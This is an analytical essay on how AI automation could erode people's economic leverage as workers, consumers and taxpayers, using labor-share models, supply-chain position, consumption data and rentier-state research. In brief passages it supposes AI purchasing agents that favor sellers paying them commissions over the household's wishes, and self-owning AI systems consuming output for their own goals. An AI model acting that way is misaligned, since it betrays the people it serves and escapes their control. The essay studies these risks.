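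The production function also assumes that doubling both labor and compute doubles output, and that doubling all the work doubles the benefit to consumers. The first assumption may not hold, because rare minerals may limit growth whatever AI can do. The second may not hold because consumers tend to shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer. If they eventually spend most of their income on goods and services they want people to provide, the labor share need not fall to zero.

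The most important objection for wages is that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, whereas today's economy has already automated a great deal. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would gain from going from partial to full automation, and note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also warn that great wealth could give the owners of AI companies overwhelming political power, in which case Restrepo's assumption that workers receive what they add to output might not hold.

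Finally, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms have so far made up for much of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient chips. If compute did level off, the labor share would too. In the small economy above, it would stay at 10 percent if compute stopped at 900, but a walkout would still cost the owners nothing once they stopped paying wages.

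### Whether human work has a limit

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a different conclusion about wages by modeling automation as a threshold that rises as technology advances. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do the task. Machines can do every task below the threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

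Suppose an economy has 4 units of capital and 1 unit of labor, a unit of either does a unit of work, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (the ease of replacing one with another) is one half. If machines can do nothing, the wage is 1. When they can do 55 percent of tasks, the wage is about 2.6, because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and machines do plenty of work alongside them. At 70 percent the wage is down to 2.0, and at 80 percent it is back to 1, even though a fifth of tasks still need people. Beyond that point it stays at 1, because there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only people can do. Some have to compete with machines, so every worker earns what a unit of capital earns.

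These numbers help to reconcile the two papers. Restrepo's guarantee is that full automation does not take wages below 1, their level before any automation. Korinek and Suh's collapse is the fall from 2.6 to 1, and an economy that has already automated about half of its tasks is at the 2.6 peak. Thompson and colleagues' doubt about the starting point is therefore well founded, at least when capital does not grow.

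If capital does grow, wages can recover. With 9 units of capital instead of 4, the wage is 3.2 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and the outcome depends on the tasks that remain. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever as long as enough highly complex tasks remain at every stage, but they still collapse in the end if too few remain.

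They simulate four cases:

- In the business-as-usual case, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, and wages grow about as fast as they did over the past century.
- In the baseline AGI case, task complexity has a maximum that machines reach within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- In the aggressive AGI case, the same thing happens within five years.
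- In the last case, AI automates many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has caught up.

The last case supports the point in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall when automation moves too fast, even if machines never do all the work.

Restrepo's assumption that every type of work has a finite α corresponds to the case with a maximum. One argument for a maximum is that the brain has finite computing power. The usual reply is that technology keeps creating new jobs, but Korinek and Suh think that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, consists of describing a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points out that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI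 case, which already assumes a maximum. She is drawn to the idea that human work has no limit, but she also reports an objection she finds hard to answer, which is that firms have a reason to automate human work as long as it earns significant wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, the pace of automation does not depend on wages.

A society could also reserve some tasks for people by choice. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. But such jobs give people leverage only if other work stops without them. Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary. If it is, a judges' strike would be disruptive, but the economy could keep growing. This leverage also depends on the law that reserves the jobs for people, which a legislature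 could later change to let machines do them.

### Sudden and slow stops

All of these formulas assume that the remaining workers, machines and compute have already moved to where they are most useful. That takes time, so a sudden stop in human work reduces output more than a gradual one.

Suppose output requires ten essential jobs in equal amounts. People do all of one job with 10 units of labor, and 90 units of compute do the other nine. Compute could do the people's job just as well but currently does not. The labor share is 10 percent. If half of the people suddenly stop working, their job gets done at half its usual rate, and total output falls by 50 percent. Once firms move enough compute to that job to balance all ten, each job gets 9.5 units instead of 10, and the loss shrinks to the 5 percent in the earlier table. If the same people leave over several years, firms can move compute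 gradually, and output never falls by more than 5 percent.

When a stoppage cuts off supplies, a factory with a week's stock of parts loses no output until the parts run out. The loss therefore starts small, rises as stocks run down, and falls again as firms find substitutes. How quickly it falls depends on whether a substitute exists and is cheap enough to use. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain the cheaper option for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Firms that use people for such tasks are unlikely to have machines ready to replace them in a stoppage.

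Restrepo ends by observing that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in an AGI world we would not be missed. The second claim assumes an economy that has finished adjusting, and output could still fall sharply right after a walkout. In gradual disempowerment, however, people withdraw from work slowly and firms adapt at each step, so the large sudden loss that would have revealed firms' dependence on people never occurs. AI may therefore reduce the output lost five years after a walkout much sooner than it reduces the output lost after a week, and a model should track both.

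### Positional power

Some groups of workers could do far more damage by stopping work than their pay suggests. For example, a port might add 2 units of value a day. Factories that add 30 units a day use parts that arrive there, and builders who add 20 use what the factories make. A long dockworkers' strike would put those 50 units of daily output at risk. A strike by furniture makers who add 10 units a day and sell only to households would put nobody else's output at risk. The furniture makers have the larger labor share, even though the dockworkers could disrupt more output by striking.

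Sociologists call this positional power. *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone, 1983) links it to strikes, and *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977* (Wallace, Rubin and Griffin, 1989) examines it in the United States. These studies compare industries, so they don't fully capture the position of occupations spread across many of them. Truck drivers, for example, work for retailers, farms and factories as well as trucking companies.

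*Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, moves the analysis from industries to occupations. It combines official input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs, to produce a network of how much every occupation depends on every other. The author then measures an occupation's position in three ways:

- Downstream influence is how far a disruption in the occupation spreads to the work that depends on it.
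- Network centrality is how well connected the occupation is within the whole network.
- Brokerage is how far the occupation links parts of the economy that have few other connections.

The study follows occupations over the years and relates each of these to wages, union membership and exposure to strikes. The abstract gives no estimates, so it does not establish whether an occupation's position raises its pay.

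In *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power*, Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz (2024) study how hard products are to replace and how this relates to labor shares, using data on 14 sectors in 248 European regions between 2000 and 2010. For each sector, they trace the main links between suppliers and users. They treat the product as generic and easy to replace if the links form a star, with many industries connected to one hub, and as tailored to particular users if the links form a chain. Sectors with more chain-like links had higher labor shares, even after the researchers controlled for differences in unionization and unemployment. This relationship explains differences between places better than changes over time, so it offers little help in predicting what happens to workers as AI spreads. It could also reflect the special skills that such products need, which would raise pay without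 any threat to stop work.

The two approaches can disagree about which workers have leverage. Nearly every industry uses electricity, so electricity workers would score high on centrality. Under the European measure, the same widespread use would tend to count as a sign that electricity is easy to replace, though few factories can do without it for a day. Neither approach measures withdrawal loss, which depends on both how much output relies on a product and how quickly users can find another source.

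A job also keeps its position in the network when people no longer do it. If AI takes over the cranes, the dockworkers lose their power even though the port's place in the input-output table has not changed. A model of disempowerment would therefore need to combine the network with an estimate of how much of each occupation's work still needs people.

### What accumulates

None of the four measures is a stock.

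| Measure | Kind of variable | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | Flow of money to households, in dollars per year | Growth of capital while some tasks still need people | Automation that outpaces the growth of capital |
| Labor share | Auxiliary variable, a ratio without units | Scarce human skills in work that holds back the rest | Growth of compute once computers can do all bottleneck work; higher profit margins |
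| Withdrawal loss | Auxiliary variable, in dollars per year or percent of output | Essential jobs that only people can do; a sudden stop | Available substitutes; time to adjust |
| Position in supply chains | Auxiliary variable, an index or dollars of dependent output | More industries that rely on the work; fewer other suppliers | A second supplier; AI that can do the job |

Output depends on the stocks of machines, compute and people with each skill, and Restrepo's version with scientific research adds the stock of knowledge. Before AGI, knowledge grows through the work of human researchers. A year-long strike by scientists would hardly affect that year's output, but it would slow this growth and leave output below its old path for a long time afterward. After AGI, research depends mainly on compute, so the strike would lose its delayed effect as well.

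A workforce loses its skills gradually when no one new is trained. Suppose an electricity company employs 1,000 grid engineers, hands their work to AI and stops training new ones. If 5 percent of the remaining engineers retire each year, about half are left after 14 years. If the AI then failed, each of them would have more leverage than any of the original 1,000 had, until the company trained others.

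## Consumer demand: how much of the economy answers to household spending

People whom firms no longer need as workers may still matter to them as customers. American households spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Spending has a clearer unit than most measures of influence, but the total doesn't show what firms would lose if households stopped buying and other buyers replaced them.

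### The stocks behind spending

If time stopped, nobody would be buying anything. People would still have bank balances, shares, houses and debts, and they would still hold claims to future income, such as a job, a pension or a legal right to benefits. These are the stocks, and spending drains one of them:

change in household wealth per year = wages + capital income + transfers − taxes − spending

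Wealth also affects spending. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of shares they own. On that estimate, rising share prices caused about half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025. If an AI bust wiped out $3 trillion of share value, households would spend about $81 billion a year less, or under 0.4 percent of their total spending.

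A modeler who draws consumer demand itself as a box makes demand persist without explaining why. Drawing wealth as the box instead explains why demand persists and for how long. For example, a household that spends $30,000 a year, loses its wages, and owns $200,000 of shares returning 5 percent can keep up its spending for about eight years by selling some shares each year. Its consumption would not change until the money ran out, even though it would have been selling its shares to richer buyers all along.

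Claims to income need their own boxes, because they drain in different ways. Layoffs end jobs, owners sell shares, and legislatures repeal benefits.

### The level of spending and its share

Suppose households buy 70 units a year, the government buys 15 and firms invest 15, all of it produced domestically. A few years later households buy 84, the government buys 16, and firms invest 40 because they are building data centers. Household spending has risen, but its share of all purchases has fallen from 70 percent to 60, as in the earlier example of a growing economy.

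Now suppose that 20 of those 40 units of investment are imported chips. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the imports to get a GDP of 120. Households' 84 units are 70 percent of that, the same as before the boom. Consumption's share of GDP can therefore stay level while households make a shrinking share of all purchases.

Something like this may be happening in the United States. Consumer spending was 67.6 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 (Marketplace, *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?*, 2026). The share was 67.4 percent a year earlier, based on the FRED figure for consumer spending and the GDP figure in Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, so it did not fall during a year of heavy AI investment. But investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter,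 while consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent, according to the first official estimate, described in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Chip imports surged at the same time, and Econbrowser finds that imports offset much of the investment boom's contribution to GDP. BEA's later estimate, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), revised both investment and consumer spending upward.

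Consumption's share of GDP can be high even when households are doing badly. In FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, it rises from 74 percent in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932, when households were much poorer but investment had fallen even faster than consumption. In 1944 the share was below half, because the war effort took much of what the country produced, while rationing and official pressure to save limited consumer spending.

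### How much the richest tenth spends

A dollar counts the same whoever spends it, so households with more money have more influence over what firms make. Estimates of the share of consumer spending that comes from the highest-earning tenth of Americans differ by a factor of two. Moody's Analytics, a research firm, estimated it at 45.8 percent in 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey showed 22.9 percent in 2024. The average household in the top tenth spends 7.6 times as much as the average household in the rest on the higher figure, and 2.7 times as much on the lower one.

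Moody's infers each income group's spending by using wealth data to estimate how much the group saves, then subtracting that from its disposable income. Its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending fell from 49.2 percent to the current level after it changed how it accounts for taxes. The economist Antoine Levy objects that most estimates give the top tenth only 30 to 37 percent of disposable income, and that their share of spending must be lower still because they save more of their income. The objection is strong, though some rich people spend more than their income by borrowing against their assets.

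The survey has the opposite weakness. It captures less than 60 percent of the spending in the national accounts (Horwich, 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*), and the richest households are the most reluctant to answer. A prototype official series, which adjusts the survey to match the national accounts, puts the top tenth's share at 26.3 percent in 2000 and 25.7 percent in 2023.

The trend is also disputed. Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, does not insist on the 45 percent figure, but he is confident that the share has risen a lot over 30 to 35 years. Researchers at the Dallas Fed, using a version of his method, found that the top fifth already accounted for 53 percent of spending by the 1990s and averaged 57 percent between 2020 and 2025. Given Levy's argument, the true share of the top tenth is probably closer to the official figures than to Moody's, but a modeler should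 run the model with both.

### Whether firms will always need customers

A common reply to fears about AI and wages is that firms would lose sales if they impoverished their own customers. On this view, automation cuts wages, workers buy less, firms sell less, and firms with idle capacity stop buying machines. If this balancing loop were strong enough, automation would stop while people still had money to spend.

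A firm that replaces workers loses little of its own sales as a result. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year in wages by replacing workers who spent all their pay, a thousandth of it on the firm's products. The firm loses $1,000 of sales, and other firms lose $999,000. Each firm therefore gains by automating, even if total sales fall.

The outcome for all firms together depends on who else is buying. Suppose workers spend all their wages, while owners spend half their profits on themselves and save the other half, which pays for investment such as data centers.

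| Case | Wages | Transfers or dividends to ordinary households | Owners' consumption | Investment | Total sales | Household share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Wages halve, investment unchanged | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 71% |
| Wages halve, investment rises | 30 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 100 | 65% |
| No wages, owners buy everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
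| No wages, ordinary households receive 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

When wages halve and investment stays the same, sales and the wage bill both fall by 30. Profits stay at 40, so the owners as a group lose nothing. The economist Michał Kalecki made this point about profits in the 1930s. The loop can still slow automation, because firms with unsold goods have less reason to expand. That effect ends once firms spend 35 on data centers and owners spend 35 on themselves, since sales are then back at 100 with half the wages.

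Economies have grown before without relying mainly on household spending. In the late nineteenth century, American businesses invested heavily in railroads while workers earned little, and in 1944 the government bought much of what the country produced. A skeptic can answer that railroads were worth building only because people would eventually ride on them or buy what they carried, and that wartime buying was temporary. Data centers also need someone who wants what they produce, but that could be a small number of owners, a government that wants weapons, or an AI system with goals of its own, rather than most of the population.

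Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, models the demand loop mathematically. Households spend a fixed fraction of all income, and firms can't sell more than that. AGI capital grows through research and by improving itself. Stiefenhofer concludes that weak demand can cap this growth, which keeps wages above zero in the long run.

The equations don't support that conclusion. The model assumes that AGI capital improves itself faster than it wears out, so it would keep growing even if nobody bought its output. If research adds 2 units a year and self-improvement adds a net 4 percent, the formula for the level at which growth stops gives −50 units. Households' income also equals firms' costs, so if households spend 90 percent of it, firms that pay out 100 can sell at most 90 and always lose money. This happens because households are the only buyers,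 so the model assumes the dependence on customers that is in question. The proof that wages fall to zero also requires a value of the substitution parameter outside the standard range. Within the range where machines and people are substitutes but not perfect ones, wages rise under the same formula as AGI capital grows, even as labor's share shrinks.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, take the opposite approach. They leave preferences and markets mostly unspecified and expect households to save enough to sustain growth, so a shortage of customers never holds back automation. Neither paper therefore shows how strong the loop is, which would require a model in which investment can replace household spending and firms respond to unsold goods.

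### Spending without wages

The last row of the table shows that household spending can recover completely even when labor's share of income is zero. The 60 units could come from a universal basic income funded by a tax on profits, or from dividends if ordinary households owned 60 percent of the firms and spent what they received. Either way, households buy 80 percent of output, as they did before automation.

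Transfers can restore demand only if the recipients spend more of each dollar than the people taxed. In Stiefenhofer's model everyone spends the same fraction, so taxing the owners of AGI and handing out the proceeds does not change total demand, although he describes transfers as a way to sustain it.

Growiec and colleagues write a country's disposable income as its people's after-tax income from wages, physical capital and AI services, plus transfers. They subtract the income from capital and AI that foreigners own, and note that ownership by autonomous AI systems would have the same effect on the distribution of income at home. Suppose wages are zero and capital and AI earn 100. If residents own all of it, they have 100 to share. If foreigners or AI systems own 75 and the state can't tax them, residents have only 25 to share, however much the state redistributes.

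The central question is therefore who owns what. Everyone has one brain, but ownership of capital is concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. They expect physical capital such as computers and robots to become the scarcest input and its share of income to rise toward 100 percent, so they favor giving everyone capital, or an income, funded by capital taxes, that rises with capital income. A fixed payment would give people less influence as the economy grew. If the economy in the table grew tenfold and the payment stayed at 60, it would buy 6 percent of output.

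The main reply is that transfers depend on whoever pays them. In the last row, owners pay 60 in tax and get it back as sales. If the state abolished both the tax and the payments, the owners would lose 60 of sales and save 60 of tax. They would still have 40, and would no longer need to use machines and energy to make goods for everyone else. The recipients' withdrawal loss, measured against the owners as a group, is therefore zero. Recipients can still influence what firms make, because firms compete for the 60, but they can't use their spending to defend the payments.

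Shares are more secure, since dividends don't need a new budget every year and shareholders have a legal title. But they still depend on courts and a state that enforce property rights, and people who sell their shares lose the income. Stiefenhofer treats redistribution as a repeated bargain between people and the owners of AGI, and finds that stable agreements can exist but that concentrated political power or an unforeseen technological shock can break them. A model that tracks only household spending would show 80 percent until the year the payments stopped, so it also needs to record where the money comes from. Whether the state needs its citizens' money is a separate question that depends on its tax base.

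### AI agents as buyers

The consumption share measures household spending, regardless of who chooses the purchases. If an AI agent buys groceries with a person's card, statisticians count the purchase as household consumption. Algorithms already recommend products, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on more purchasing decisions.

Under Dahl's subtraction, a person still has influence if the purchase would have been different had she wanted something else. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and lets an agent choose the brands for $20,000 of it. If the agent follows the household's wishes, the household may even gain influence, because software can check the origin of hundreds of products in seconds. If the agent favors sellers who pay it a commission, the household has little say over where the $20,000 goes, even though its total consumption is still $60,000.

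Purchases that AI agents make for firms or for themselves would lie outside household spending. Kulveit and colleagues cite the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. A growing economy could then devote nearly all its output to computation that no person wants. The national accounts would show some of this as investment. But computing services that one firm buys and uses up in making something else are intermediate inputs, which GDP leaves out to avoid double counting. The consumption share could thus miss much of the trade between machines.

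### Boycotts

People have influence simply by buying what they want. They can also deliberately withhold money by boycotting a company.

The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, shows both the strength and the limits of consumer boycotts. Black residents, who made up about three quarters of the bus company's riders, stayed off its buses from December 1955 to December 1956. By April the company was losing money and was ready to stop enforcing segregated seating, but the city, which did not depend on fares in the same way, went to court to make it continue. Segregation on the buses ended only after federal courts ruled against it.

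Many modern boycotts are shorter and prompt a counter-campaign. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu studied Goya Foods, whose chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. One case can't establish how often boycotts work, but this one shows that online anger can be a poor guide to lost sales.

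A boycott of one firm is also much easier than a boycott of the whole economy. People who avoid one brand buy another, so they give up little, and the economy's total sales hardly change. Refusing to spend at all means going without food and housing, and a family that delays buying a car may still buy it a month later. The poorer 60 percent of households account for 23 percent of consumer spending, according to Moody's, so even if they all stopped spending, more than three quarters of consumer sales would remain. Households can't directly boycott a chipmaker that sells only to data centers. To put pressure on it, they would have to boycott a firm further along the supply chain that still depends on their spending.

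## The tax base: how much the state depends on taxing people

Even if firms no longer need people as workers or customers, governments may still need them as taxpayers. Taxes in the 38 OECD countries, most of them rich, averaged a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the increase to higher labor taxes.

### Bargaining with those who pay

Political scientists have long argued that rulers grant rights in return for revenue. In 1990 Charles Tilly traced this through European history, where rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that no state can force everyone to pay taxes, so states rely on people who pay more or less willingly because they think the state keeps its side of the deal and their neighbors pay too.

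Rentier state theory applies the same reasoning to governments that don't need their people's money. Mahdavy published the earliest modern study in 1970, mostly about Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited an influential collection in 1987. A government with oil revenue can spend on the elites and soldiers whose loyalty it needs without taxing its citizens. Citizens then have less reason to demand a say in government and less to bargain with.

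Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument about oil revenue to AI profits. They expect that a government living on AI profits would lose less by neglecting its people's skills or restricting their liberties. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument to companies. They argue that whoever earns money from AI has little financial reason to invest in people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a related outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, one that is unlikely but very damaging.

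A government that depends on taxing people has a reason to listen to them and a reason to make them productive, and one reason can weaken while the other remains. Suppose a state collects 30 percent of earnings, and schooling that costs it $20,000 raises a worker's pay by $5,000 a year for 40 years. Ignoring interest, the state collects an extra $60,000 and comes out ahead. If AI reduces the pay gain to $500 a year, the state collects only $6,000 and loses money on the schooling. It may still get most of its revenue from people at that point, and so still have a reason to listen to them. The incentive to educate depends on how much revenue additional schooling brings in, while the incentive to listen depends on how much revenue people could take away. Governments also fund schools because parents vote.

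### Which revenue counts as human

The measure that fits the bargaining argument is the share of a state's revenue that would disappear if people stopped earning and spending. Multiplying this share by total annual revenue gives the state's withdrawal loss in dollars per year.

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) breaks down the average member's tax revenue in 2023, and a companion chapter (OECD, 2025) splits personal income tax by type of income. That split covers 29 countries, so the three income tax rows below are estimates for the OECD as a whole.

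| Source | Share of tax revenue | Would it vanish if people stopped earning and spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | Yes |
| Income tax on wages and self-employment | about 19% | Yes |
| Value added tax and other consumption taxes | 31.3% | Mostly |
| Income tax on pensions and benefits | about 3% | Partly, but the state pays much of this income itself |
| Income tax on dividends, interest and rent | about 1% | Only if firms need people |
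| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | Only if firms need people |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | Not at once |
| Other | 2.6% | Mixed |

Social contributions and taxes on work supply about 45 percent of tax revenue, and consumption taxes bring the share to about 76 percent. Employers pay part of the social contributions, but only because they employ people.

The share of tax revenue that depends on people is higher than 76 percent today, because most firms would earn no profits to tax if all their workers and customers disappeared. Similarly, a complete walkout would destroy a larger share of output than the share of income that goes to labor. As firms learn to run without people, they would still earn taxable profits during a stoppage, and the true share would fall toward 76 percent even if the figures in the table stayed the same.

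A modeler should not count all personal income tax as tax on human labor, because some of it falls on capital income. That part is small on average, but it was 17.9 percent of income tax in Greece and 13.6 percent in Norway. In an AI boom, taxes on dividends and share sales could grow quickly while the national accounts still recorded them as paid by individuals.

A state's dependence on taxing people should be measured as a share of all its revenue, including revenue other than tax. The OECD counts as tax only compulsory payments for which the payer gets nothing specific in return, so it leaves out the profits of a state oil company. In a rentier state, those profits may make up most of the budget. A state that owned AI companies could likewise look dependent on taxpayers in the OECD's figures while getting most of its revenue from the companies' profits.

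So far the shares have moved slowly. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries, but income tax on employees' pay rose as a percentage of GDP in 18 of them. Corporate tax grew from 9.0 percent of the average OECD country's tax revenue in 2010 to 11.9 percent in 2023. Across 135 jurisdictions, its share rose from 12.3 percent in 2000 to 17.3 percent in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Most of these changes came before AI could replace many workers, so they are a poor guide to its effects.

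Countries also differ in which kind of disempowerment would reduce their tax revenue first. Middle- and low-income countries raise over half of their tax revenue from taxes on goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, while rich countries rely more on income taxes and social contributions. A fall in wages would therefore cut revenue directly in Germany, but mainly through lower household spending in a poor country.

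### Size, mobility and the right to tax

The size of the tax base is the total dollar value of everything a state could tax. If AI profits double and wages stay the same, the base grows but the human share of revenue falls.

Mobility is how far a tax base shrinks when the tax rate rises, because its owners move it, hide it or stop producing it. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that governments concede most to the taxpayers whose wealth is mobile. Suppose a state collects 50 from workers and 50 from AI companies, and raises both tax rates by a tenth. Workers' taxable income falls by 1 percent, so they now pay 54.5. The companies move 12 percent of their profits abroad, so they now pay only 48.4. Each group supplied half of the revenue before the increase, but the state has to negotiate with the companies over what they will pay.

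In *Position*, a paper that argues for taxes on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that multinationals can transfer their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. AI companies are well placed to do this, but most workers can't do the same with their wages. Even when the human share of revenue is high, it therefore overstates people's bargaining power relative to that of AI companies.

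The legal right to tax persists until someone changes the law, so it behaves more like a stock than revenue does. A legislature could keep the right to set any tax rate on wages long after wages had disappeared, and an oil monarchy may leave its citizens' incomes untaxed for decades and still keep the right to tax them. But the right gives nobody leverage unless the state needs to use it.

### The same economy with two tax rates

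The human share depends on tax rates as well as on AI. If the state taxes only wages and profits,

human share = (wage tax rate × wages) / (wage tax rate × wages + profit tax rate × profits)

Suppose wages are 60 and profits 40. AI then raises profits to 240 while wages stay at 60, so labor's share of income falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. The wage tax is 30 percent throughout, and the profit tax is either 5 or 30 percent.

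| | Revenue from wages | Revenue from profits | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, profit tax 5% | 18 | 2 | 20 | 90% |
| After AI, profit tax 5% | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| Before AI, profit tax 30% | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| After AI, profit tax 30% | 18 | 72 | 90 | 20% |

When the state taxes labor and profits at the same rate, the human share of revenue equals labor's share of income. When it taxes profits lightly, it still depends on people for 60 percent of its revenue after AI arrives, but it has only a third as much to spend.

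If people stopped earning, the state would lose 18 in every row. Losing 18 out of 30 would close most of its schools and hospitals, while losing 18 out of 90 would cut its budget by a fifth. A model that tracks the amount would show no change in people's leverage, while one that tracks the share would show it falling from 60% to 20%. The share seems more relevant to a threat, since a government fears losing the services and salaries that keep it in power.

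Payments from the state to households can make the state look more dependent on taxing people than it is. Suppose the state with 90 in revenue pays 60 of it to households and taxes what they buy with the money at 20 percent. It gets 12 back, and the human share of revenue seems to rise from 20 percent to 29. But if the state stopped the payments, it would save 60 and lose only 12. A modeler should count only revenue from money that people did not first receive from the state.

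In Stiefenhofer's model, the state taxes only AGI income and pays out all the revenue as a basic income. People therefore supply none of the state's revenue at any tax rate. His measure of "human economic power" is labor's share of income before tax, which does not include the tax rate, so the model cannot show that the state has stopped needing its citizens' money.

### Evidence from oil states

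Rentier state theory implies that oil revenue makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after controlling for income and other differences. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

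Such comparisons can mislead. A country may depend on oil because its government was too weak or corrupt for other industries to develop, and the same history may have kept it undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, which removes the influence of national characteristics that stay constant. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their resource wealth grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected and eight as possibly harmed.

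Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had become democratic further and faster. Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group for that part of their study. Countries also produced little oil for most of the 200 years studied. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

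Andersen and Ross found that countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with oil, and at five times the rate when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers. The result also held in statistical models that compared each country with itself over time, and for any dividing year between 1982 and 1990.

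They attribute the change to who received the oil income. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the income from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated contracts and nationalized the industry, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. Oil began to hinder democracy only after governments could fund themselves with oil income, as rentier state theory predicts.

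The explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Many countries without oil became democratic in the 1980s and 1990s for other reasons, such as the end of the Cold War, and oil states may have stayed undemocratic partly because foreign powers supported their rulers. Andersen and Ross also mostly measured the value of oil produced per person, not the share of revenue it supplied. They had good reason to, since measures of dependence on oil look high in any poor country that produces little else. The human share of revenue has the same flaw, because it can be low either when a state has plenty of oil or when it is bad at collecting taxes.

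Most of this research asks whether dictatorships become democratic, but people in rich countries want to know whether democracies would decay. Caselli and Tesei found in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2011) that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies, while autocracies tended to become more autocratic. Ross writes in *Politics of the resource curse* that many puzzles remain and that solving them will take new data from within countries as well as across them.

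### How far AI income resembles oil

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because both need huge amounts of capital, a few companies or states control them, and their owners can earn money without needing most of the population. They suggest that one warning sign of the intelligence curse would be government revenue that looks less like the OECD average and more like that of Norway (about 30 percent from oil), Saudi Arabia (75 percent from oil) or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining).

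Norway and Congo have nearly the same share but have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and civil service Norway had before it found oil. They cite research that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already highly democratic. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions made the difference.

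Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more closely matched pair, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues' statement that most people in Oman and other oil states live in abject poverty is therefore wrong about Oman. Eibl and Hertog's explanation for the difference is that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. The pair shows that a government can stop needing its people's taxes and still fear a revolt, so a model needs a separate variable for the threat of revolt.

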